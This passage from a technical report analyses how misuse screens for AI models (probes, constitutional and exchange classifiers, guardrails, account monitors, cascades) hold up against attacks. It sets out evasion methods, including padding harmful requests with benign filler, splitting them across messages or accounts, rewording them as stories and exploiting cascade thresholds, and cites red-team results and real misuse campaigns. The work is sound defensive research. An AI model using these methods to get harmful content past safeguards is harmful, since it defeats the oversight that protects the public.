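| Attention | short and long | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% | 7.04% |
| Rolling window (selected) | short | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 6.71% |
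| Rolling window, scored with maximum | short | 1.73% | 1.85% | 0.5% | 12.75% |
| AlphaEvolve's later design | short | 4.76% | 1.72% | 0.1% | 5.37% |

On the team's weighted measure of all errors, the probe trained on long texts scored 2.38% and the three alternatives scored between 2.50% and 2.64%. These differences are too small to rank the four. The long-trained probe was also evaluated in separate work, and its 1.34% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of misses out of the 231 long attacks that the other figures seem to be based on.

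Training on long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because of memory. If a model's activations were 4,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, the activations for a million-token text would take up 8 gigabytes. The long texts' activations did not all fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build a system that swapped them in and out.

Training a probe on long texts costs 22 times as much as training it on short ones, but this may still be affordable because the probe is small. The expense matters more to a team that trains many probes, as this one did when it tried 100 random starting points for each design. Picking the best of the 100 typically lowered the weighted error by only about 0.3 percentage points, while training on long texts lowered the attention probe's weighted error by 1.15 points. A developer using an attention probe could train five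 on long texts for roughly the cost of 100 on short ones, and would probably get a lower error.

A developer with a free choice of design should probably change the pooling rule first, because this adds almost no computation and limits what filler can do at any length. An attention probe learns to handle only the lengths it trains on. In the earlier example, each tenfold increase in length requires a gap about 2.3 larger, so a model with a bigger input limit might need a new probe. Probes trained on long texts might also have benefited from seeing similar filler in training. Both the benign and the harmful long test inputs contained code repositories, and Kramár and colleagues don't state whether the long training texts used different ones. Familiarity can't explain the results of the probes trained on short texts, which had never seen such filler.

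Training on long texts has one clear advantage over rules based on the maximum, which tend to raise more false alarms as texts get longer. Long benign examples train the probe directly not to flag harmless text. Combining the two methods seems the natural next step, but the study did not include a rolling-window probe trained on long texts.

### How Anthropic varies its training data

Besides varying the length of the synthetic examples for its constitutional classifiers, Anthropic translates and paraphrases them, varies the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), applies known jailbreak techniques and combines these changes. It has also used a model without safety training to write new attacks, including long ones assembled from a template. Some training examples were longer than 100,000 tokens. The input classifier's instructions also include a warning about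 harmful requests buried in harmless text.

The published ablations vary one part of the training at a time. In one, classifiers trained with more kinds of alteration generally caught more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. That experiment used a quarter of the training data and tested only how many kinds were used, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. None of the ablations isolates the effect of padding.

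A second ablation supports padding the benign examples too. Adding synthetic harmless examples to a general pool of benign text improved robustness by more than 40%. This makes sense when false alarms are limited, because if harmless chemistry questions score 0.8, the threshold has to be above 0.8, and the screen misses every attack that scores below it. A screen that gives high scores to long benign documents would have the same problem.

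Hard negatives help only if their labels are right. Data from automated attacks had helped an earlier prototype, but Anthropic left it out when training the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign examples came too close to the forbidden topics and made the training data noisy.

The best evidence that this training generalises comes from 5,681 attacks built with alterations that the researchers had kept out of training. The system refused more than 95% of these attacks with the classifiers, against 14% without them. This was partly due to the output classifier, which faced less unfamiliar material because a strangely altered request may still lead to an ordinary harmful answer. Anthropic also suspects that many of these attacks made the model's answers worse and so easier to recognise. Input classifiers alone performed worse on the unfamiliar attacks than on familiar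 ones, but the drop was smaller for larger classifiers.

Training an output classifier on padded answers raises a further difficulty. The classifier estimates the probability of harm after every token, and training compares each estimate with the label for the whole answer. If filler follows the harmful passage, this penalises the classifier for lowering its estimate again, even though the service would already have stopped the answer. Anthropic's solution was to move gradually from the current estimate *p*ₜ to the highest one so far:

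(1 − *ω*) *p*ₜ + *ω* max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

Here *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, because using the maximum from the start can make training unstable. Filler before the passage still counts as harmful under this scheme. The weighted loss in Anthropic's later probes corrects this problem.

### Guardrail models trained on long text

There is little direct evidence on whether training on diluted examples hardens guardrail models. Developers could check this by training the same guardrail twice, with and without such examples, and running both versions on a test like LongGuard. No such comparison seems to be public. Chen and colleagues blame short training texts for the problem, but both of their fixes leave the guardrail's training unchanged.

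In six guardrails, the attention heads that pick out a harmful passage were mostly the same as in the general-purpose models the guardrails were built from, but they favoured the passage more strongly. At 32,768 words, the top 5% of heads' share of the attention to the passage was 7.9% to 19.9% higher than in the original models. So ordinary fine-tuning already strengthens the right mechanism, even at lengths where the guardrails fail. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that training on padded text, which would strengthen the mechanism on purpose, could help.

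In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) describe a guardrail that the software company ServiceNow trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 282 long documents, such as incident reports and conversations, and inserted harmful content at various positions in about half of them. It caught 96% of the safety risks and falsely flagged 1% of the safe texts. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it caught only 78% of the risks.

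The first result is much better than anything in LongGuard at similar lengths, but it doesn't show that the long training texts were responsible. Kasundra and colleagues did not train a version on short text for comparison. They list typing errors, character substitutions, paraphrases and changes of word order as alterations, but don't mention padding. The long test may also have been easy, because the same guardrail did worse on public collections of mostly short text, which is supposed to be easier. There it caught 89% and falsely flagged 11%.

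A second in-house test used records of AI agents at work, some of them also 32,000 tokens long. AprielGuard caught 77% of the unsafe records, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 46% and the strict Qwen3Guard 25%, each with a 2% false alarm rate. But AprielGuard had trained on agent records, and Kasundra and colleagues write that other guardrails are not built for such material. AprielGuard's lead could therefore come from that training and have little to do with length.

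### Training an anomaly detector on altered graphs

*MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a more developed example from intrusion detection, a detector trained on deliberately altered provenance graphs. Its training data includes only normal activity, because real attacks are too scarce to learn from.

The alterations add or remove events, add or remove programs, files and connections, or swap the attributes of two items of the same type. Rules keep the results plausible. A program may write to a file, for example, but two network addresses can't have a direct link. The detector makes two altered versions of each graph and learns to represent them as similar to each other and different from other graphs. For versions *i* and *j* of one graph, training reduces

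−log [ exp(sim(*i*, *j*) / *τ*) / Σₖ exp(sim(*i*, *k*) / *τ*) ]

where sim measures similarity, *k* runs over the graphs in the comparison and *τ* is a temperature. This is contrastive learning. Afterwards the detector groups its representations of normal activity into clusters and flags whatever lies too far from the nearest cluster centre.

Sang and colleagues compared MirGuard with three other detectors while an attack manipulated up to half of the graph. These are the F1 scores:

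| Detector | No manipulation | Added events, 50% | Added events and changed attributes, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatrace | 0.949 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| MAGIC | 0.970 | 0.533 | 0.655 |
| FLASH | 0.972 | 0.657 | 0.777 |
| MirGuard | 0.989 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

MirGuard's advantage appears large, but its size is uncertain because some of the rivals' figures can't be right. With added events, MAGIC's precision was 0.334, which would limit its F1 to 0.501 even if it caught every attack, yet the table gives 0.533. MirGuard's own precision fell from 0.981 to 0.861 in the same test, so padding also made a larger share of its alarms false.

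In the ablation, Sang and colleagues trained versions of the detector on only one type of alteration each and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Surprisingly, the version trained on the type of alteration used in the attack did worst in two comparisons. Against attacks that add events, the version trained on altered events scored 0.961, slightly below the versions trained on altered attributes (0.963) and on added or removed items (0.971). Against attacks that change attributes, the version trained on altered attributes scored lowest, at 0.947. If training protected only against the alterations it included, the matching version should have scored highest both times. This is only a hint that the detector learned something more general, because the differences are small, they come from one dataset, and no version was trained without alterations.

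None of the attacks was tailored to MirGuard. They altered the graph in the same broad ways as MirGuard's training did, and the strongest changed 50% of the graph, the same proportion as in training.

Developers could apply this method to a misuse screen by penalising any difference between its scores for the same passage surrounded by two different fillers, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong labels. They could do this for both harmful and benign passages, because they can generate harmful text far more easily than real intrusions.

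### Can training cover what an attacker will do?

Augmentation protects a classifier against the alterations in its training data and similar ones, but an attacker can use others. Retrained spam filters worked only until spammers found new words. With dilution, the seriousness of this problem depends on how much choice the attacker has.

Training can easily cover length and position, two of the attacker's three choices, because each is a single number. LongGuard's eight lengths and five positions make only 40 combinations. The third choice, the filler, is practically unlimited, but much of its variety may not matter. If a screen trained on code, chat and encyclopedia articles does equally well on contracts and novels, it has probably learned to ignore ordinary filler, and an attacker gains little by pasting in whatever document is at hand. The developer should judge this by the screen's worst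 result on any held-out domain, because the attacker can choose the domain.

Coverage is weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a screen misses 2% of padded texts. If the same 2% of passages get through in any filler, new filler doesn't help the attacker. But if every passage has an independent 2% chance with each new filler, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is about 64%. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, but a tester can tell them apart by putting each passage into many different fillers and counting how often it gets through.

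Training on natural filler therefore seems sufficient when three conditions hold: the harmful passage stays in plain words, the text is no longer than the training examples, and the attacker can't test many fillers without drawing attention. A commercial screen backed by account reviews may meet all three, but a guardrail that anyone can download fails the third because the attacker can test many fillers on a private copy unnoticed.

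If filler changes what a passage means, the correct label may change too. The developer then has to label each padded text individually instead of copying the passage's original label.

Training on diluted text also does little to help classifiers catch disguised text. Kramár and colleagues' probe, trained on long inputs, still missed 35.5% of short attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. A developer can reword training passages before padding them, but 40 combinations of length and position, six filler domains and ten kinds of rewording produce 2,400 variants, and an attacker could still evade the classifier with a kind of rewording outside those ten.

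## When no single passage is harmful

Scanning in windows, scoring by the maximum and training on padded examples all depend on the text containing a passage that would look harmful on its own. Some harmful texts contain no such passage. A person's working hours, home address and holiday dates are each ordinary facts, but someone who has all three can work out when the house is likely to be empty.

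Suppose a screen cuts a harmful text into 20 windows and gives each a 2% probability of being harmful. The highest score is 2%, far below any usable threshold. The multiple-instance rule from the spam filters combines these weak signals into a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, for the whole text. But it also gives 33% to a harmless text whose 20 windows score 2% each. No rule that receives only the separate scores can tell these texts apart, because they differ in how their parts fit together, so a classifier has to read the parts together.

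Reading the whole text conflicts with the defence against dilution, because most of the guardrails that did so in the LongGuard tests failed to detect a small harmful part.

Probes are a partial exception, because the activations they read depend on all the text so far. If those activations come to represent the request that the pieces form together, the probe's scores may rise from that point on, and the maximum score will reflect the increase. This is plausible, but Anthropic's published probe results don't separate split-up requests from other attacks.

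Detection also depends on who combines the pieces. If the model does, the harmful content has to appear somewhere in its output, where a screen can find it. But if a person collects several harmless answers and combines them elsewhere, the complete version never passes through the service.

### Judging the answer together with the request

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers used separate screens for the input and the output, and the output screen checked answers without the request. Testers got past them by spreading a harmful request across a longer text, or by having the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who had read the request could understand it.

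Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first judges the request alone. As the model writes, it judges the answer so far together with the request, checking again after each batch of tokens. The developers used their existing input classifier for this, without special training. Reusing saved computation on the request keeps the repeated checks practical, but screening still took 50% more computation than before.

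A classifier can often detect a split-up request once the model starts to answer, because the model tends to reassemble the pieces in ways that resemble the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. A disguised answer is also easier to recognise when the classifier can see the request that set up the disguise.

Anthropic compared the two systems by asking testers to find a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. At the thresholds used, both systems refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

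| | Separate input and output screens | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Queries by testers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 10 to 32 | 1 to 32 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

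The rate fell by about half, but the exchange classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities, too few for a precise estimate. The intervals in the table assume that vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate, and the exchange classifier's interval covers almost all of the other one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, we would expect about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier's share of the queries, and it would have two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time. Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because a tester may send thousands of queries while refining one attack, so the queries aren't independent trials.

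The systems also guarded different models. Anthropic doubts that this matters much, because it found in earlier work that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Still, Opus 4 may refuse more attacks by itself, which would make the exchange classifier look better than it is, or it may be better at following a request disguised in a complicated way, which would make the classifier look worse.

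Other evidence supports this. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to a later version, which used exchange classifiers in two stages. That is almost exactly the same rate, although the testers' questions and rewards had changed. The exchange classifier also refused less real traffic than the old pair, so its robustness didn't come with extra false alarms. It is probably better, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

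An exchange classifier is still vulnerable to dilution, because filler in the request can change how it classifies the answer, as happened with the guardrails that She et al. tested. The red-teaming comparison didn't vary input length.

### What splitting costs the attacker

A model answers questions less accurately when it also has to reassemble the request and disguise its answer. Anthropic measured this on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, with two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

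The questions are four-option multiple choice, so guessing scores 25%. The model normally scores about 49 points above guessing, but it scored only seven points above with the first attack and 24 with the second. An attacker using the first attack would get answers little better than guesses to questions of this difficulty, while one using the second would keep about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

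Both attacks targeted the same model and combined splitting with disguise, so the scores don't show how much damage splitting does alone. The gap between the two attacks' scores is worrying. Anthropic expects attackers to find others that lower scores less, and a more capable model's scores may also fall less.

Padding a request with benign text may degrade the model's answers less than splitting the request up does, because the model has nothing to reassemble or decode. Developers should measure the effect of padding separately, by asking the model hard, harmless questions surrounded by the same filler that the attacks use.

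### Following a conversation

Harm can also build up over many messages. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on simulated conversations with AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web search to carry out tasks. In one set, the user reached a harmful goal through three to thirteen smaller requests. In another, the harmful instruction was hidden in outside content that the agent read.

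The three main monitors all used the same model, Gemma 4, and differed in what they read and judged:

| Monitor | Recall on split-up tasks | First flag came in time | Ranking score on hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Reads the conversation, judges what the requests add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Reads the conversation, judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |

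The first two columns allow false alarms on up to 10% of benign conversations. In the last column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Reading the whole conversation raised recall by about 17 points. But the monitor that saw one message at a time caught 78% of the tasks, so most of them must have included at least one step that looked suspicious by itself. When every step is harmless by itself, context presumably helps more and overall recall is lower.

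What the monitor was asked mattered as much as the context. Every conversation in the second set contained a hidden instruction, which the agent ignored in the benign ones. A monitor that judges the whole conversation reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent follows it. Asking about the agent's latest action fixed this with almost no loss of recall on the split-up tasks.

Guardrail models can miss split-up tasks even when they see the whole conversation. With the full transcript, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of these tasks and Qwen3Guard caught 69%, while Gemma caught 81% from single messages.

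Pramod and colleagues also tested a mild form of dilution across a conversation, inserting an unrelated benign request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones. Recall fell by one to five points for every Gemma monitor. A typical task had seven harmful requests, so this added about three benign ones, and roughly 70% of the user's requests were still part of the attack. The result doesn't show how well the monitors would perform if only 1% of the requests were part of the attack.

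A flag counted as "in time" if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Nearly all the failures were early flags, but many were only slightly early. The monitor that judged the requests together often flagged the user's message just before the agent acted on it. Counting only its flags on the agent's own messages raises its in-time rate from 17% to 41%. Other early flags fell on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves and that an honest user might also take.

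The monitors are also far from ready to block anything. A 10% false-alarm rate is much too high for that, and at 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat had no usable threshold. A single model wrote every agent message and tool result in the benchmark, and Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on it don't show robustness to a deliberate adversary.

### Counting flags on an account

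A user can also spread requests over many separate conversations. A provider can respond by recording the flags on each account and investigating accounts with too many, but it has to decide where to set the threshold.

Suppose an account sends *N* requests, of which *H* belong to an attack. The screen flags each attack request with probability *r* and each harmless one with probability *f*. The expected share of requests flagged is

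*f* + (*H*/*N*)(*r* − *f*)

and the expected number is

*Nf* + *H*(*r* − *f*)

*H*/*N* is again the harmful share, measured over an account instead of a text. As the user adds harmless requests, this share shrinks towards zero and the flag rate approaches that of an honest user. Any user can therefore dilute the flag rate, just as benign text dilutes the mean in a probe, but adding requests never lowers the number of flags.

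But a count punishes people for using the product a lot. Take *f* = 0.05%, the share of real queries that Anthropic's latest system refused, and suppose that the screen flags one attack request in five because each piece looks fairly innocent:

| Account | Requests | Expected flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, no filler | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Same attacker with filler | 5,000 | 6.5 | 0.13% |
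| Honest occasional user | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| Honest heavy user | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.05% |
| Honest automated service | 50,000 | 25 | 0.05% |

A flag-rate limit that easily catches the first attacker would miss the second. A limit of four flags would usually catch the second attacker, but it would also catch about a quarter of honest users who send 5,000 requests and nearly every service that sends 50,000.

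The provider can compromise by comparing an account's flag count with the count it expects for that many requests. If false flags are independent, an honest account averages *Nf* false flags, with a standard deviation of about √(*Nf*). At 5,000 requests, that is 2.5 give or take 1.6, so the attacker's four extra flags are about 2.5 standard deviations above average. At 50,000 requests, it is 25 give or take 5, and four extra flags are within normal variation. Filler still helps the attacker, but halving the signal takes four times as many requests, compared with twice as many if the provider tracks the flag rate.

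Real false flags aren't independent. They concentrate on users whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as toxicologists and security researchers, so despite the average of 2.5, many accounts have none and a few have dozens. The counting period also matters, because every regular user eventually reaches the threshold if flags never expire, while a patient attacker can stay below it if only the past month counts.

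### Keeping the most suspicious requests

A count discards the content of the requests, which a reviewer needs to see how the requests fit together. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of showing a classifier a user's past requests.

They first showed that single requests reveal little. The guardrail Llama-Guard-3 scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on requests that each covered part of a harmful question (0.5 is again chance). Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Training evidently helps, but a classifier still has little to detect when a request contains almost no evidence of harm.

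The simpler monitor read only the user's most recent requests, always fewer than 100. It worked well when about half of the requests were harmful. It failed as the proportion of harmless requests rose, because newer requests pushed older ones out of the set it read.

The better monitor selected each user's highest-scoring requests, up to 30, and used a second classifier to assess them together. With Llama-3-70B as the second classifier, the score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama-Guard-3, a much smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Recognising a pattern across 30 innocent-looking requests seems to require a capable model.

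This is the maximum rule applied to the 30 highest-scoring requests instead of one, and it also becomes less reliable as the history gets longer. A harmless request can displace a harmful one only by scoring higher. Harmless requests would fill the list if about 8% of a 400-request history outscored the harmful ones, but in a history of 40,000, fewer than 0.1% would be enough. Brown and colleagues used histories of at most 400 requests, and even then a large proportion of harmless requests increased false alarms considerably for every classifier they tested.

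### Connecting accounts

Any record kept per account fails when one person uses many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that works on all traffic at once:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score, taking its own conversation into account.
2. A second model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar conversations have similar lists.
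3. The system adds the request to the closest existing cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from. If their highest scores add up to more than a threshold, or if the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse.

Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation, and about 99% of requests had almost no delay. Step 4 adds up a fixed number of top scores, so adding harmless conversations to a cluster can't lower the sum.

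The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, in ordinary coding and web traffic. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the campaigns with false-alarm rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. To catch 85% at that ratio, the new monitor had to flag 4.3% of benign conversations and the ordinary one 9%.

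Pooling weak evidence across accounts helps, but both monitors do worse as background traffic grows. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of pooling also narrows and that their monitor does not solve the problem. A ratio of a hundred to one is also far less background traffic than the one in 100,000 assumed earlier for real use. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, ten million harmless conversations would bring 147,000 wrongful refusals. The recall figures are lenient too, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests.

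Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found, among other problems, that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the developers removed duplicates and ranked the evidence. The monitor also turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing one try many variants and leave similar attempts behind, even when they switch accounts. This gives it an advantage over a screen that keeps no record of earlier attempts, since each failure adds to the evidence against the attacker.

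### What providers have found

Providers' threat reports confirm that people split misuse across requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware. The models refused direct requests, so the operator asked for pieces of code that were not malicious in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. The same code recurred across conversations, a pattern that clustering could detect. OpenAI disabled the accounts.

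Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger case. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state broke attacks on about thirty organisations into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that the work was defensive testing. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, but a small number of the intrusions had already succeeded. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second, so a monitor that correctly flags an attack a day later may be too late. The company has since been working on ways to detect attacks split up in this way.

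The clearest real case of dilution across accounts involved model distillation rather than dangerous text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect. A single prompt might ask only for careful data analysis. The sign of misuse was tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through IP addresses, request metadata and, in one case, shared payment methods, none of which filler text can hide.

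None of these reports gives a miss rate, since a provider can describe only the misuse it found. They also show that the requests from one account don't always come from one person. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers who had stolen a company's key to the service used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the company was still using the service, its ordinary requests would have diluted the attackers' harmful ones, and a ban would have cut off the company too.

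## Combining screens and deciding whether they are good enough

A cascade saves providers a lot of money by running the expensive screen only on texts that the cheap screen flags. But attackers can then also succeed by adding just enough padding to get a harmful text past the cheap screen.

### Two thresholds

The cheap screen gives each text a score *s*, and the operator sets two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂:

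- If *s* ≤ *τ*₁, the text passes.
- If *τ*₁ < *s* < *τ*₂, the expensive screen decides.
- If *s* ≥ *τ*₂, the cascade flags the text without asking the expensive screen.

Moving the thresholds further apart sends more texts to the second screen and so uses more compute. Anthropic omits the upper threshold, which protects users from the first screen's false alarms but doesn't reduce its misses.

The first screen has to use very little computation because it runs on every text. In an earlier Anthropic cascade, both screens were language models. The first used about a third as much computation per text as the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second screen used one unit per text, then for every 100 texts the first used about 33 units and the second 10, so the first accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing the first screen with a probe removed nearly all of its share.

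### How dilution gets through a cascade

Suppose the expensive screen catches 95% of the diluted attacks it receives, but the cheap screen scores most of them as clearly benign and forwards only 20%. The cascade then catches 0.20 × 0.95, or 19%. Improving the expensive screen hardly helps:

| Cheap screen forwards | Expensive screen catches, of those | Cascade catches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 19% |
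| 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 40% | 95% | 38% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% |

A tester who gave all the diluted attacks straight to the expensive screen might report a recall of 95%. That figure would be correct but nearly useless for judging the cascade, in which the expensive screen receives only some of the attacks. The cascade would catch between 15% and 20% of all diluted attacks, depending on how many of the expensive screen's misses are among the texts it receives.

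An operator can check for this problem without harmful texts by measuring how the forwarding rate changes with text length. If the first screen forwards 5% of short benign texts and almost no long ones, it is probably averaging away whatever made the short ones look suspicious.

The best repair is to choose a first screen whose pooling rule keeps the highest score from any short stretch of text. The operator can also lower *τ*₁ for long texts. Sending every long text to the second screen, which uses more compute, would close the gap but can lose most of the compute savings. If 1% of requests have 500,000 tokens and the rest have 2,000, the long ones contain about 72% of all tokens.

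### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues screened cases first with their selected probe, which uses ten-token rolling windows, and deferred some of them to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that this cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The version they highlight defers about 8% of cases to Flash.

Those two figures don't quite fit together. If every text cost the same to check, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as checking everything. The deferred texts may have been shorter than average, or the two figures may describe different threshold settings. An appendix also gives the share deferred as about 3% for what seems to be the same setting. The saving is large in any case, but a developer shouldn't count on a fiftyfold saving.

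A cascade can beat its own expensive screen because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. For example, Flash flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives, while the probe flagged only 6.71%. Beyond a certain point, deferring more cases to Flash increased the cascade's error.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. Kramár and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals overlap for most settings. Most of the uncertainty comes from the probe, since another 100 random starting points would have produced a different best probe. They also swept the thresholds on the test data to plot the results, which makes the best setting look slightly better than it would on new data. They don't consider this a problem, because they varied only one parameter.

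An operator who wants an average cost between those of two settings can choose between them at random for each text. Kramár and colleagues point out that this helps attackers, who can resend a request until they get the more lenient setting. An operator who only wants the lowest error can always use a single setting.

The cascade's miss rate on long attacks isn't reported separately, but the miss rates of its parts put an upper limit on it. The probe missed about 3% of those attacks and Flash about 6%. As long as *τ*₁ is no higher than the probe's usual threshold, the cascade can't miss more than about 9%, the sum of the two. The mean probe missed 99% of the same attacks, so this calculation would give no useful limit for a cascade that used it.

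### Anthropic's final system

In Anthropic's final system, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Anthropic keeps the probe's score in the sum because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On attacks collected from human testers, the probe agreed less with the classifier than two classifiers agreed with each other, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either one alone.

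A low probe score counts twice, because it makes escalation less likely and also lowers the final sum. Suppose the system escalates at −4 and refuses above 0, and the classifier gives an exchange +3. If the probe gives it −1, the final score is +0.8 and the system refuses. If something in the text lowers the probe's score to −3, the exchange still reaches the classifier, but the final score is −0.3 and the system allows it. Anthropic's probe uses a moving average, so distant filler shouldn't lower its score the way it lowers a mean. A tester should still check the final score as well as whether the exchange was escalated.

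In the month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic mentioned earlier, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier described in the previous section. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

#### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Anthropic then paid people to attack the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. As in the earlier tests, the goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of eight questions about weapons. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

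Anthropic found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, the lowest rate of any system it tested, but this doesn't show that the final system is more robust than the two-stage version before it. The two-stage version had five in 569,000, which is equivalent to 1.7 in 198,000, so finding only one could easily be luck. The stronger reason to prefer the final system is that it costs about an eighth as much to run and seems at least roughly as robust.

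The two-stage version also shows that a system can do well in this kind of test and still have universal jailbreaks. In the reward programme, more than half a million attempts failed to get answers to all eight questions at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Anthropic discloses in a footnote that a few expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean result comes from the same kind of programme, with about a third as many attempts.

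### Reworded attacks

A screen that withstands padding can still be easy to evade in other ways. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as parts of stories. To make sure that the rewriting hadn't made the requests harmless, a second model checked that the answers were at least as harmful as those that a Gemini without safety training gave to the original requests. The test set had 431 items:

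| Screen | Diluted attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Rolling-window probe, scored with maximum | 1.73% | 22.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 33.87% |

The selected probe's miss rate was 14 times as high on reworded attacks as on diluted ones. This isn't surprising, because its pooling rule protects only against filler. Prompted Flash missed half as many reworded attacks as the probe, which is a good reason to include a language model in the cascade. But Flash can help only with attacks that the probe forwards.

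The attention probe scored with the maximum missed just 3.94% of the reworded attacks, but it also flagged 70.49% of harmless conversations about security. Its low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise disguised attacks.

These attacks come from a single round of rewriting, so they don't show what an adaptive attacker could do. The team also tried an automated attacker that had ten turns per request and was told after each one whether it had got past the screen and whether the answer was harmful. The feedback didn't help, as ten fresh first attempts succeeded more often than ten turns with feedback. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised its success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%.

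Even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts, a 26% success rate per attempt is bad for the defender. If attempts were independent and every request were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The real figure must be lower because some requests are harder than others. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

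### An acceptance procedure

Someone who has to approve a screen should write down the required error rates before seeing any results. Otherwise it is tempting to decide that whatever the screen achieved is good enough. The requirements should be separate for each range of lengths, because an average over all texts hides the long ones. These figures are only an example, and the right ones depend on the harm and the product:

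| Length in words | Highest miss rate | Highest false-alarm rate | Harmful texts needed, if none missed | Benign texts needed, if none flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 5% | 0.05% | 59 | 5,990 |
| 2,000 to 32,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 59 | 2,995 |
| Over 32,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 29 | 598 |

The last two columns give the smallest samples that could demonstrate each rate with 95% confidence, for reasons explained below.

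The tests then go as follows:

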